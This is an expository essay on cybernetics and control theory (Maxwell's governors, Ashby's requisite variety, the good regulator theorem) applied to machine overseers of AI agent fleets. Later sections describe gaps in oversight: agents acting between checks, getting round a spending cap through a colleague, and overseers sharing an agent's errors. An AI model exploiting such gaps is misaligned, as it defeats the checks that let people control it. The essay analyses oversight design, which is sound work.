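# Cybernetic and Systems-Theoretic Views of Control, and What They Say About Machines Managing Machines

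## What is a control loop, and what does it mean for one machine to manage another?

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves by acting, detecting the result and adjusting the next action. Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics used to determine when such adjustment succeeds or fails. Both are based on feedback, the return of a system's output to its input. Thermostats, cruise control, aircraft, chemical plants and living bodies all depend on it.

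The thing being controlled is often a machine with its own controller. One machine manages another when it measures the other's behaviour, compares it with some standard and acts to change it, whether by giving the other machine a new goal, narrowing its limits or switching it off. A machine in this role is called an overseer. Whether a society could rely on overseers, perhaps in several layers, depends on properties found even in the simplest control loops.

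### The parts of a loop

A thermostat holds a room near a temperature that someone has chosen, called the set point, say 20 °C. A sensor measures the air, the thermostat subtracts the reading from the set point, and the difference (the error) determines how much heat the heater gives. The warmer air reaches the sensor and the cycle starts again. Anything that pushes the room away from 20 °C, such as an open window, a cold night, or a dozen guests, is a disturbance. The thermostat is the regulator, or controller, which is the part that observes a system and acts to keep some quantity within limits. A control textbook from Pearson reserves "regulator" for systems that hold an output steady against unknown disturbances, and uses "servo" for those that follow a moving target, such as a gun mount tracking an aircraft.

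Most household thermostats only switch a heater on and off, but one that varies the heat in proportion to the error is easier to calculate with. Suppose its heater gives 1.8 kilowatts for every degree the room is below 20 °C. This figure is the gain, which measures how strongly the regulator responds to a given deviation. Suppose also that the house loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C, because at that temperature the heater gives 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 kilowatts and the house loses 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 kilowatts.

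When the temperature outside falls from 0 °C to −10 °C, the thermostat raises the heat and the room settles at 17 °C, one degree lower than before, with 5.4 kilowatts going in and 5.4 leaking out. A heater fixed at 3.6 kilowatts also held the room at 18 °C when it was 0 °C outside, but in the colder night the room drops ten degrees, to 8 °C. The thermostat is an example of closed-loop control, while the fixed heater is open-loop control, which acts without measuring the result.

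The thermostat still misses its set point of 20 °C. A gain of 3.8 would bring the room to 19 °C on the milder night, and a higher gain would bring it closer. But delay, the time between a change in the system and the correction taking effect, limits how high the gain can go. Radiators stay hot after the air has reached 20 °C, so a strong correction that arrives late carries the room past the set point and triggers a correction in the other direction.

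All of this is negative feedback, which reduces a deviation. "Negative" means that the response opposes the deviation, and implies no criticism. If an electrician crossed the wires so that the heater gave more heat as the room grew warmer, the same parts would produce positive feedback, which enlarges a deviation. A room half a degree too warm would then keep getting warmer until the heater reached its maximum. Positive feedback also causes the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

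A system is stable if it tends to return towards its former state after a disturbance. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary that accompanies Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, gives the engineering version, that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. A stable system can still hold to a bad target. A thermostat set to 35 °C will keep a room at an unbearable temperature, and nothing in the loop will detect that the setting is wrong.

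### From Watt's governor to cybernetics

James Watt fitted a governor to his steam engines in 1788. Two weighted arms turn with the engine, and when it speeds up, they swing outwards and narrow the steam valve. By 1868 England had more than 75,000 governors, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of university lecture slides. Engineers mostly built them by trial and adjustment. That year the physicist James Clerk Maxwell asked why some worked and others shook.

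In *On Governors*, Maxwell first distinguished two devices that were both called governors. In what he called a moderator, the correction depends on the present error, so an engine given extra driving power still runs a little fast. Watt's device is a moderator, and so is the thermostat that settles at 18 °C. In a true governor, the correction keeps growing as long as the speed is above normal, so the engine returns to exactly the speed its owner wanted.

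He then listed what a small disturbance can do. It can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing back and forth ever more widely, or swing back and forth ever less. A good governor permits only the disturbances that die away, with or without swinging. For one governor, which the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments, Maxwell worked out the exact condition, and it amounts to this:

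(F/M + Y/B) × Y > G

M is the inertia of the machine and B is that of the governor's moving piece. F measures how hard excess speed pushes on that piece, Y is the friction-like resistance that slows it, and G is how steeply the braking force increases as the piece moves. If M, B, F and Y all equal 1, the governor is stable for any G below 2. With a G of 3, it makes the engine lurch. Doubling Y raises the limit on G from 2 to 6, which is why Maxwell recommended hanging a weight in a viscous liquid. Jenkin's machine had adjustable settings, and the experiment agreed with the mathematics. Regulation became faster and faster as he turned it up, until the governor began to dance and the main shaft began to jerk.

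The paper also considers a case that bears directly on machines managing machines, a compound governor in which one governor worked through another. Maxwell found that each governor had to meet its own condition for stability, but he admitted that he could not show this was enough. *Feedback Control* records that Edward John Routh found the general test for stability in 1876 and Adolf Hurwitz an equivalent one in 1895. Their test applies to the equation of the whole assembly, so an engineer who has certified each part separately still has to run it.

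Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to study feedback through his work on anti-aircraft guns. Wiener (1948) explained in *Cybernetics* that aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. That could be 20 seconds later, the historian Peter Galison says in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow built a device that used statistics of one pilot's recent movements to predict the next ones. It never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, agrees that the predictor never worked very well, and thinks it was important because of what it taught its designers about feedback loops.

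The same equations could describe a person aiming a gun and a motor turning one. Wiener described feedback as using the difference between an intended pattern and the actual motion as a new input. A ship's steering engine works this way. If the feedback is "too brusque", the rudder overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until the mechanism breaks down in wild oscillation, which engineers call hunting. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether patients ever showed anything similar when they reached for a pencil. Rosenblueth said they did, in a condition called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. One matching symptom is weak evidence for a theory of the nervous system, but it persuaded the three to publish jointly in 1943. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, from the Santa Fe Institute's press, describes the founding step as extending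 an engineer's idea to machines, animals and people. Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. In a passage in documenta's *cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine*, he credited Maxwell with the first significant paper on feedback.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presented the idea in a textbook that required only elementary algebra. He focused on what a machine does more than what it is made of, so that the same vocabulary could describe a valve, a reflex and a market. He held that a regulator's power depends on its variety, the number of distinguishable responses it has, and that designers can build hierarchies of regulators that together regulate more than one could alone.

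By the 1970s the subject had split into separate fields. Control engineering studies how to design controllers for physical equipment and prove that they are stable. The British theorist Stafford Beer led management cybernetics, which studies firms and governments as regulating systems. Social systems theory, above all in the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, studies societies as systems that sustain themselves through communication. Complexity science studies how large numbers of interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part has.

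Some scholars doubt that cybernetics was ever a single science. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *Cybernetics* (1996), wrote that it "seems to have dissolved into the others", though he credits it with about a dozen useful ideas and pieces of mathematics. He objects that control works differently in animals and machines, that neither resembles control in societies, and that the three share only general advice, such as the need for a channel of information. In 2021 he added that he had been a little harsh, because he had wrongly assumed that everyone who needed those useful ideas had already absorbed them.

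In the opening chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby wrote that one branch of science cannot prove laws about another, though it can offer valuable suggestions. That seems the right standard. A result about a fault in governors gives us reason to look for the same fault in a bureaucracy or a network of AI systems. To establish that the result holds there, someone must first identify what corresponds to the gain and the delay in that system and measure both.

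### Three arrangements of machines

Controllers can stand in different relations to one another, and the relation affects what can go wrong.

Controllers are stacked when one sets the goals or limits of another, or can stop it. For example, a home energy manager might read the electricity meter and lower the thermostat's set point from 20 to 18 °C when consumption runs over budget. The thermostat is the inner loop and works in minutes. The energy manager is the outer loop, which works over hours and does not control the heater directly. It has authority over the thermostat but much less information than the thermostat has, since a meter reading does not show whether the people in the house are cold.

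Controllers that share a resource act on the same thing, but none has authority over the others. For example, an upstairs shower and a downstairs shower may draw on the same hot pipe, each with a valve that holds its water at 38 °C. When the upstairs valve opens wider, pressure in the pipe falls and the downstairs shower cools. The downstairs valve opens in response, and the upstairs shower cools again. The pipe couples the two valves even though neither is faulty and neither measures the other.

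Two controllers are rivals when each treats the other's success as a disturbance. For example, a heater set to 22 °C might share a room with an air conditioner set to 18 °C, on a day when the room would stay at 20 °C with both switched off. If each has a gain of 1.8 kilowatts per degree, the heater adds 3.6 kilowatts and the air conditioner removes 3.6, so the room stays at 20 °C and the energy is wasted. If both machines are governors in Maxwell's sense, with a correction that grows for as long as the error lasts, each raises its output until it reaches its limit.

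A rival that can learn is harder to control than an air conditioner. Najafi and Galison discuss Wiener's distinction between an opponent like nature, which cannot change the rules, and one that can bluff and change strategy to win. Weather disturbs a thermostat without adapting to it, whereas Wiener's pilot would start to zigzag once the shells began to burst.

One machine can belong to several arrangements at once. An energy manager supervises a thermostat, shares a power grid with the neighbours' energy managers, and may bid against them for cheap electricity. The same is true of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal with little human direction. One agent may supervise a second while competing with a third for computing time.

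### The dispute over machine overseers

Some hold that only machine overseers are fast and numerous enough to regulate a society full of machines. The anti-aircraft gun is an early precedent. Wiener reports that the speed of aircraft had made every classical method of directing fire obsolete, so designers had to build the calculations into the apparatus. If machines are too fast and too numerous for people to review, then on this view human supervision amounts to open-loop control, in which someone fixes the settings and learns the result too late to correct it. Ashby's hierarchies suggest a solution in which a few people set goals for overseers that regulate many machines on their behalf.

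Others hold that each added controller is a new source of instability. FBSwiki lists the drawbacks of feedback alongside its benefits: used badly, it can destabilise a system, it carries sensor noise into the system's behaviour, and it makes previously separate parts depend on one another. A machine that oversees another adds its own gain, delay and sensor. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* contrasts the thermostat, which reliably does what it is set to do, with more complex feedback systems, which even well-trained operators can lose control of. On this view, a society that adds a machine to watch every unreliable one is building a very large version of Maxwell's compound governor without an equation that describes the whole system.

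## How much must a regulator be able to do?

An overseer can fail because it has too few responses for the situations it meets. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby worked out the minimum number it needs by treating regulation as a game between two players. The disturbance moves first, then the regulator sees that move and replies. A table fixes the outcome of each pair of moves. The table represents how the outside world works, which the regulator cannot change.

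### Ashby's table

The table below replaces the letters in Ashby's table with temperatures, which are easier to follow. Suppose weather and guests can push a room above its set point by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 9, and a cooler has three settings, which remove 1, 2 or 3 degrees. Each entry shows how many degrees too warm the room ends up, with negative numbers meaning too cold.

| Disturbance | Remove 1 | Remove 2 | Remove 3 |
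|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| +2 | 1 | **0** | −1 |
| +3 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| +4 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| +5 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| +6 | 5 | 4 | **3** |
| +7 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| +8 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| +9 | 8 | 7 | **6** |

Ashby's result requires that different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response, so that no outcome appears twice in the same column. The cooler meets this condition because taking two degrees off different temperatures leaves different temperatures.

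Each setting can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so with three settings a single outcome can cover at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances therefore result in at least three different outcomes, and the entries in bold show one way to reach that minimum. To bring the room to exactly 0 every time, the cooler would need nine settings. In general, r disturbances and c responses result in at least r/c different outcomes.

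Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Measured in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, nine disturbances have a variety of about 3.17 and three responses a variety of about 1.58. That leaves at least 1.58 bits, which is three outcomes again:

outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − regulator variety

This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, so no new device or circuit will overturn it. But many real systems don't meet the condition that no outcome repeats within a column. A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces many kinds of bites and blows to the same negligible disturbance while the tortoise does nothing. Ashby therefore gave a second version of the law, in which the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log k if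 an outcome can appear up to k times in a column. If insulation made the nine disturbances indistinguishable in groups of three, three settings could be enough to hold the room at one temperature.

Recent restatements often omit the condition. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who propose cybernetics as a foundation for designing AI agents in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, state as a theorem that the variety left over is never less than the environment's variety minus the regulator's. The tortoise is a counterexample. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, keep the condition in another form, by counting two states of the environment as one unless they require different responses. This makes a large difference to oversight, because an overseer that can safely treat nearly all of an AI agent's actions alike has very little variety to match,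 even if the agent might do a million distinguishable things.

### What a controller has to learn

A regulator with many possible responses also needs information to select the right one. Ashby therefore treated the regulator as a communication channel that carries information from the disturbance to the response, and argued that its power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which gives a capacity of about 6.3 bits a second. If responding to gusts, traffic and shoals required more than this, even a skilled crew could not fully control the ship.

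In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit of this kind. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to ask to find out what state a system is in. Their limit is:

uncertainty removed with feedback ≤ most that could be removed without feedback + information gathered

Each bit that a controller learns about a system lets it remove at most one bit more uncertainty than it could without that information. For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it looks first, it gains one bit and can flip the switch only when it is on, so the switch always ends up off. With a sensor that is right nine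 times in ten, the controller gains about 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up on one time in ten, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the least that the limit allows.

A controller that could force the switch off would not need to check its position first. Forcing breaks Ashby's condition, since both starting positions lead to the same outcome. Similarly, an overseer can shut down every AI agent in its charge without knowing anything about them, but it then loses all their work. The overseer needs information when it wants to stop some agents and leave the rest running.

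A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes a technical correction to the no-feedback term. It must be the best result available from any starting distribution, because learning something changes the distribution the controller faces.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied their limit to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If uncertainty doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. After twenty steps without a measurement, the range of possible states is about a million times wider. They add that limiting uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient. For example, a switch that is always in the wrong position is predictable but not properly controlled.

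### Reducing variety and amplifying it

A regulator that has too little variety can either reduce the variety it has to deal with or increase its own. Stafford Beer later made both methods the basis of his viable system model, a scheme for organising firms and governments in layers.

The easiest way to reduce variety is to lower standards. If anything up to two degrees too warm is acceptable, the cooler in the table can handle every disturbance up to +5. Ashby called this solution somewhat trivial and was more interested in finding constraints, which are patterns that make disturbances less varied than they look. Ten alarms that can each be on or off have a variety of ten bits if they are independent, but only one bit if the same fault always sets off all ten. Ashby thought that when a regulator's capacity cannot be increased, the only hope of control is to find a constraint.

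Repetition is a common constraint on disturbances. Ashby described a water bath that meets one of three disturbances each minute: a draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over 400 minutes there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to plan for individually. But each disturbance needs the same response whenever it occurs, so a machine with three responses can handle any of these sequences.

Ashby also showed that testing things in groups can greatly shorten a search. Finding one faulty action among a million could take nearly a million checks if they are checked one at a time. Testing half of them together, then half of the remainder, and so on takes about twenty. This requires a test that can detect a fault somewhere in a group, and such a test may not exist for subtle misconduct by an AI agent.

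The other remedy is amplification. Suppose a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between warming and cooling. Over a year that is 36,500 one-bit choices. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, someone who designs one gets about 36 times as much regulation as they put in. In Ashby's larger example, twenty men must keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may be unable to work the controls in every room, but able to maintain two thousand air conditioners that do it for them.

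The extra capacity comes from somewhere else, so none of this breaks the law. Ashby compared it to a crane driver, who lifts a heavy load by controlling a coal-burning engine. In the two thousand rooms, the extra capacity comes partly from the people who designed the air conditioners and partly from the air itself, which acts on each machine's sensor, so no mechanic has to take a reading.

### The case for machine overseers

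These results provide the strongest argument for using machines to oversee machines. Suppose a company runs 2,000 AI agents, and each takes 500 actions a day that someone ought to approve or block, which makes a million decisions a day. Twenty reviewers who each make 400 decisions a day would get through 8,000.

Constraints help, but not enough. If one action in a hundred is harmful and the harmful ones are scattered at random, identifying them takes about 81,000 bits of information a day.8,000 yes-or-no decisions can supply at most 8,000 bits, so the reviewers could not sort the actions correctly even with perfect judgement and ideal grouping.

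If the same twenty people build and maintain machine overseers, they are like Ashby's mechanics. Ashby also proved that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever chooses its target. A few people could therefore set the limits, and the machines would keep thousands of agents within them. Without such help, formal authority adds little to how much a person can regulate. People commonly described Hitler's control over Germany as total, but Ashby applied the law to him and concluded that as a regulator he amounted to "just 1 man-power". Ashby added that this conclusion had yet to be tested.

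The argument shows that machine overseers could have the necessary capacity, but not that they would use it as intended. Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator must obey whoever sets the target, and his book takes goals as given. Both assumptions are safe for an air conditioner but disputed for an AI overseer.

Amplification can also erode the skills of the people who rely on it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that continuous use of AI contributed to endoscopists detecting fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Reviewers who leave everything to machine overseers may likewise lose the skills they would need if the overseers failed.

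### Why a single audit is not enough

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses Ashby's law to argue that a point-in-time audit alone is "in the wrong class" for overseeing a fleet of AI agents that choose their own paths. The audit happens once, while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and does not measure the variety of a fleet or an audit.

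That modesty is appropriate, since nobody has shown how many of a fleet's behaviours need different responses. The narrow conclusion still seems right to me in substance, because an auditor cannot respond to anything between visits.

An audit can still do a great deal as the first stage of an amplifier. Ashby gives the example of a man whose equipment suffers hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second. He chooses one stabiliser from a catalogue of three, and it then makes the corrections all year. An auditor who withholds approval until a company installs a working monitor does much the same. Janssen's objection applies to audits that end with a report.

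Keeping more records does not necessarily solve the problem. Janssen describes an organisation in which one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows two permitted actions. Whether there was a breach depends on whether the second agent's message drew on something the first agent had read. A log that does not record where information came from can raise suspicion but cannot show whether this happened, however long it is. Janssen plans to test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with progressively richer records, but has not reported any results.

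### Having enough responses and using them well

The law sets a necessary condition, but a regulator can meet it and still do badly. The cooler's choices in bold leave only three outcomes, but the room is on average 3 degrees too warm. If the cooler instead removes as much of the excess as it can, there are seven outcomes, but the room is on average only 2.3 degrees too warm. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out more generally that a system able to respond differently to every situation may still respond inappropriately.

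Wang and colleagues note that a large repertoire also has a drawback, because the agent must use some of its capacity to choose among its possible actions. They recommend that it normally work with a small set of actions suited to the task, and draw on the full range only when that set proves inadequate.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will actually do, its effective variety. A boiler may be powerful enough to heat a house through a blizzard, but the house will still get cold if the owner has capped the boiler's output to save fuel. An army may have enough troops and guns but be unable to move them to the right place in time. Chin and colleagues argue that effective variety is what must match the environment. An overseer that can technically halt any agent therefore adds little if its instructions discourage halting a profitable one.

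A regulator must also observe and respond in time. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year lacks what Chin and colleagues call temporal variety, however powerful its heater. Their example is the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during business hours and had to call on the French and Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. A guard who passes an entrance every three minutes may leave an intruder two and a half minutes to get in, and AI agents can do a lot in that time.

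A system that copes easily with each case on its own can still fail when many cases arrive together. Chin and colleagues mention a missile defence that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand at once. Testing a machine overseer with one misbehaving agent therefore reveals little about how it would handle a thousand.

Making overseers trustworthy can worsen these problems. Chin and colleagues argue that rules which keep a subordinate system aligned with its superior's goals often reduce the subordinate's effective variety by restricting how it can react. An overseer that must ask permission before every intervention is less likely to abuse its power, but also less likely to act in time.

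### Matching the scale of the problem

A single total for variety also hides the difference between many small problems and one large one. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of raindrops hitting a surface. A large structure can ignore small impacts but must respond to large ones or perish, and Ashby's law does not distinguish between them. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) likewise argues that good control in a complex environment depends on both variety and scale.

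Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam turned this idea into a multi-scale law of requisite variety. They use "complexity" for variety measured in bits, and "scale" for, roughly, how many components act together. A system can match its environment only if it has at least as much complexity at every scale:

C_system(n) ≥ C_environment(n), for every scale n

More complexity at one scale means less at another. In this formalism, the total across all scales equals the sum of the components' individual varieties, however the components are connected. Suppose four overseers can each allow or block one agent, giving each overseer one bit of variety. If they decide independently, they have four bits at scale 1 and none at any larger scale. They can deal with any combination of separate faults but cannot act together. If they always act together, they have one bit at each scale from 1 to 4, which is also four bits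 in total. They can stop all four agents at once but cannot stop one and spare the others.

To coordinate with the others and still use its own local judgement, each overseer needs two bits of variety instead of one. The second bit could be a joint emergency signal that it combines with its own decision to allow or block. The four overseers then have five bits at scale 1 and one bit at each of the three larger scales, for a total of eight.

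Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply the law to government. A single national education policy cannot suit towns whose schools have different needs, so a central controller that issues the same instruction everywhere fails at this task. Independent local controllers would be just as ineffective if each city had to set its own policy on international trade or regulate by itself a corporation that operates in many cities.

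This limits central control without ruling it out. A central machine could send a different instruction to every town, and it might handle far more cases than a ministry could. It would still need enough information from each town to choose the right instruction, and enough capacity to send all the instructions in time. Coordination also does not always need a centre. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that two unconnected thermostats will switch on together if their rooms get cold together. Their law can be used to prove that a particular arrangement of controllers must fail, but not that any arrangement will work.

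## Must an overseer contain a model of what it oversees?

An overseer with enough possible responses must still choose the right one for each situation, which seems to require some internal model of the machine it oversees. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, and concluded that anyone who designs a complex regulator must build a model, whether or not they intend to. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that Conant and Ashby's paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

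### What Conant and Ashby proved

As in Ashby's earlier table, the state of a system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. Here, the regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of that outcome as low as possible.

Suppose a room drifts to 18, 20 or 22 °C, each equally often. The regulator can run a heater that adds two degrees, run one of two identical coolers that remove two, or do nothing. The entries show the room's final temperature.

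| Room drifts to | Heater | Nothing | East cooler | West cooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | **20** | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 °C | 22 | **20** | 18 | 18 |
| 22 °C | 24 | 22 | **20** | **20** |

If the regulator never acts, three temperatures are equally likely, which amounts to about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Following the bold entries reduces that uncertainty to zero.

Now suppose that when the room reaches 22 °C, the regulator runs a cooler half the time and does nothing the other half. The room ends at 20 °C five times in six and at 22 °C once in six, an uncertainty of 0.65 bits. Running the cooler more often lowers the uncertainty by making the more common outcome even more common. The proof generalises this step by showing that if a regulator mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state, some change in the mixture always lowers the uncertainty, so the regulator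 was not optimal.

An optimal regulator may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, for example by tossing a coin to choose between the two coolers. Conant and Ashby regarded the coin as needless complexity. Without it, the regulator always turns on the heater at 18, does nothing at 20, and turns on the east cooler at 22. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always has this form, with one response for each state of the system.

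They called such a rule a model because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. They used the word broadly enough to include a subway map that gets only the connections right and a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains.

They concede in their commentary that the title overstates the result. The regulator with the coin does just as well but is not a model in their sense, so the theorem covers only some good regulators.

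### Why critics object to the word "model"

According to a reader's comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematician John Baez got stuck on the original good regulator paper and wrote down his own guess at its main idea. He complained that the paper used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) raises a more basic objection. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a device that copies its input to its output could count as a model of a very complicated system. In the room above, a three-line card pinned next to the heater would count as a model, even though it contains nothing about walls, insulation or weather and nobody could use it to predict the effect of opening a window.

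Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* takes the objection further with the example of a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. That constant angle is technically a function of the hole's position, so the putter counts as a model of that position.

Wentworth repaired part of the theorem by giving the regulator only indirect data about the system. The simplest regulator that makes the best decisions then behaves as if it first worked out how likely each state was and chose its response from those probabilities. It need not actually calculate them, since a long enough list of readings and responses would produce the same behaviour.

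### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) summarises the general claim that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of inputs does so because it contains a model of whatever causes them and can use that model to generate signals that counteract the inputs.

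The house in the earlier example loses 0.2 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. Its proportional thermostat settles below 20 °C because it gives no heat when the error is zero. An integrating controller, like Maxwell's true governor, adjusts the heat it is already giving. If it adds 0.1 kilowatts every hour for each degree the room is too cold, it leaves the heat unchanged when the error is zero. When it is 0 °C outside, the controller settles at 4 kilowatts and the room at exactly 20 °C.

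The temperature outside then drops to −10 °C and stays there. If the room settles fully between adjustments, it is first 10 degrees too cold, then 5, then 2.5, and after ten adjustments about a hundredth of a degree. As the heater's output approaches 6 kilowatts, the sensor measures almost no error, but the heater must keep producing that much heat. No incoming signal supplies the number, so the controller must store it. This store is the internal model. When there is no error, it keeps its value from one hour to the next, just as the cold outside does.

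The controller fully removes the error only when the disturbance is constant. If the temperature outside falls by one degree every hour, it leaves the room two degrees too cold for as long as the fall continues. To remove that error, it would need a second store that holds the rate of the fall. To cancel the swing between day and night exactly, it would need a component that oscillates with a 24-hour period.

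Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the classical proof of the principle covers linear systems whose properties do not change with time, and that extensions to nonlinear systems require further assumptions about their structure. The principle also concerns exact cancellation, which many purposes do not require. The proportional thermostat has no store, and for those purposes it is good enough.

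Thobani examines Wonham's 2018 version, which drops the restriction to linear systems. It counts a controller as containing a model if the controller's states follow a rule of their own and each state of the disturbance corresponds to a different state of the controller. A bicycle's suspension spring can meet this definition on suitable terrain, because each height of the ground gives a different spring length. But the spring holds information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, and nobody could run it in advance to predict the next bump. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must provide predictions that something uses to guide its behaviour. The integrating controller uses its stored number, but that number contains no information about when the weather will change.

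### Theorems from 2025

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines what it means to have a model, and so proves a theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer first decides which situations count as good. A regulator succeeds if it and its surroundings have a set of joint states, all good, that they never leave once in it.

For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. The room and thermostat then cycle through four joint states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20. An observer can interpret the thermostat as "believing" that the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. Each sensor reading changes these beliefs in a way that a careful reasoner could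 accept, provided the reasoner is allowed to forget some details.

Virgo and colleagues proved that such an interpretation exists for every successful regulator in a deterministic system that moves in discrete steps, even if the regulator cannot observe everything around it. The beliefs may be trivial, however. A doorstop has only one state, so its single "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that track the case. Because the theorem applies to both, Virgo and colleagues reject the advice that designers must always begin by building a model. For the same reason, a year without incidents does not show that an overseer has learned anything about the agents in its charge.

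Ruffini's approach measures how much structure a regulator and its world have in common. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given record. A good regulator makes the record of what happens simpler than it would have been without regulation. If Δ is the number of bits saved and M is the number of bits of structure that the world W and the regulator R share, then for an observed record x:

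P(W, R given x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

The constant C does not depend on the particular world or regulator. If regulation shortens the record by 100 bits, a pair that shares only 90 bits has a bound about a thousand times lower than a pair that shares all 100.

The setting is deterministic, and the probabilities come from a prior that favours short programs. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so in practice an investigator has to estimate it from the length of a compressed file. The theorem is also weaker than it may appear, because it does not exclude a regulator that shares almost nothing with the system it regulates. For example, an off switch that silences a complicated AI agent makes the record much simpler but has almost nothing in common with the agent. The bound gives any one such pair a low probability, but there are a great many such pairs.

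Virgo and colleagues also cite Richens and colleagues (2025), who look for world models in agents trained on multiple tasks. Wentworth's last and strongest theorem gives a reason why many tasks should matter.

### Spending caps and open-ended work

Wentworth asked when a regulator must store a model, rather than just behave as if it had one. In his setting, the regulator sees some data, keeps a summary, and later learns which problem it has to solve. It must decide as well as possible while storing as little as possible. If the later problems are varied enough that any difference in what the data imply about the system would matter for at least one of them, the summary must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities about the system that the data support.

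Suppose an overseer reads an AI agent's activity in the morning and must answer a question about it in the afternoon. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts about the agent might matter. If the question will always be whether the agent contacted a supplier, the overseer needs to keep only one bit. If the question could concern any of the twenty facts, it has to keep all twenty bits, which distinguish about a million situations.

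A spending cap is one of the easier cases. A payment system that enforces a limit of £1,000 a day stores the amount spent so far that day and refuses any payment that would exceed the limit. It does not need to predict what the agent will buy, or why. Much as with the doorstop, the people who installed it hold most of the relevant knowledge, and they assumed that every payment would pass through the system. If the agent can get a colleague to pay, the cap fails because its designers had a poor model of the agent's options. The cap also does not prevent the agent from spending £900 on something illegal.

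An instruction such as "do not harm the company's customers" is much harder to enforce, because it covers actions that nobody has listed. An overseer could wait for complaints and then intervene. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and thought it inferior, because some error has to occur before the regulator can act. They preferred regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. In their example, a cow in a stream of ice-cold air senses the cold through its skin, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. An overseer that blocks a harmful plan before the agent carries it out works the same way, but it needs a model good enough to predict a plan's consequences.

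The cow also keeps its slower reflex, which responds to a fall in blood temperature, in reserve. An overseer would be wise to keep a similar reserve, because its predictions may be wrong. A copy of the agent used as the overseer would already contain a model of the agent, but the two might make the same mistakes.

### When the overseen machine learns

Conant and Ashby assumed that each state of the system keeps occurring with the same frequency. They allowed for slow change, but noted that the regulator's model must then change too.

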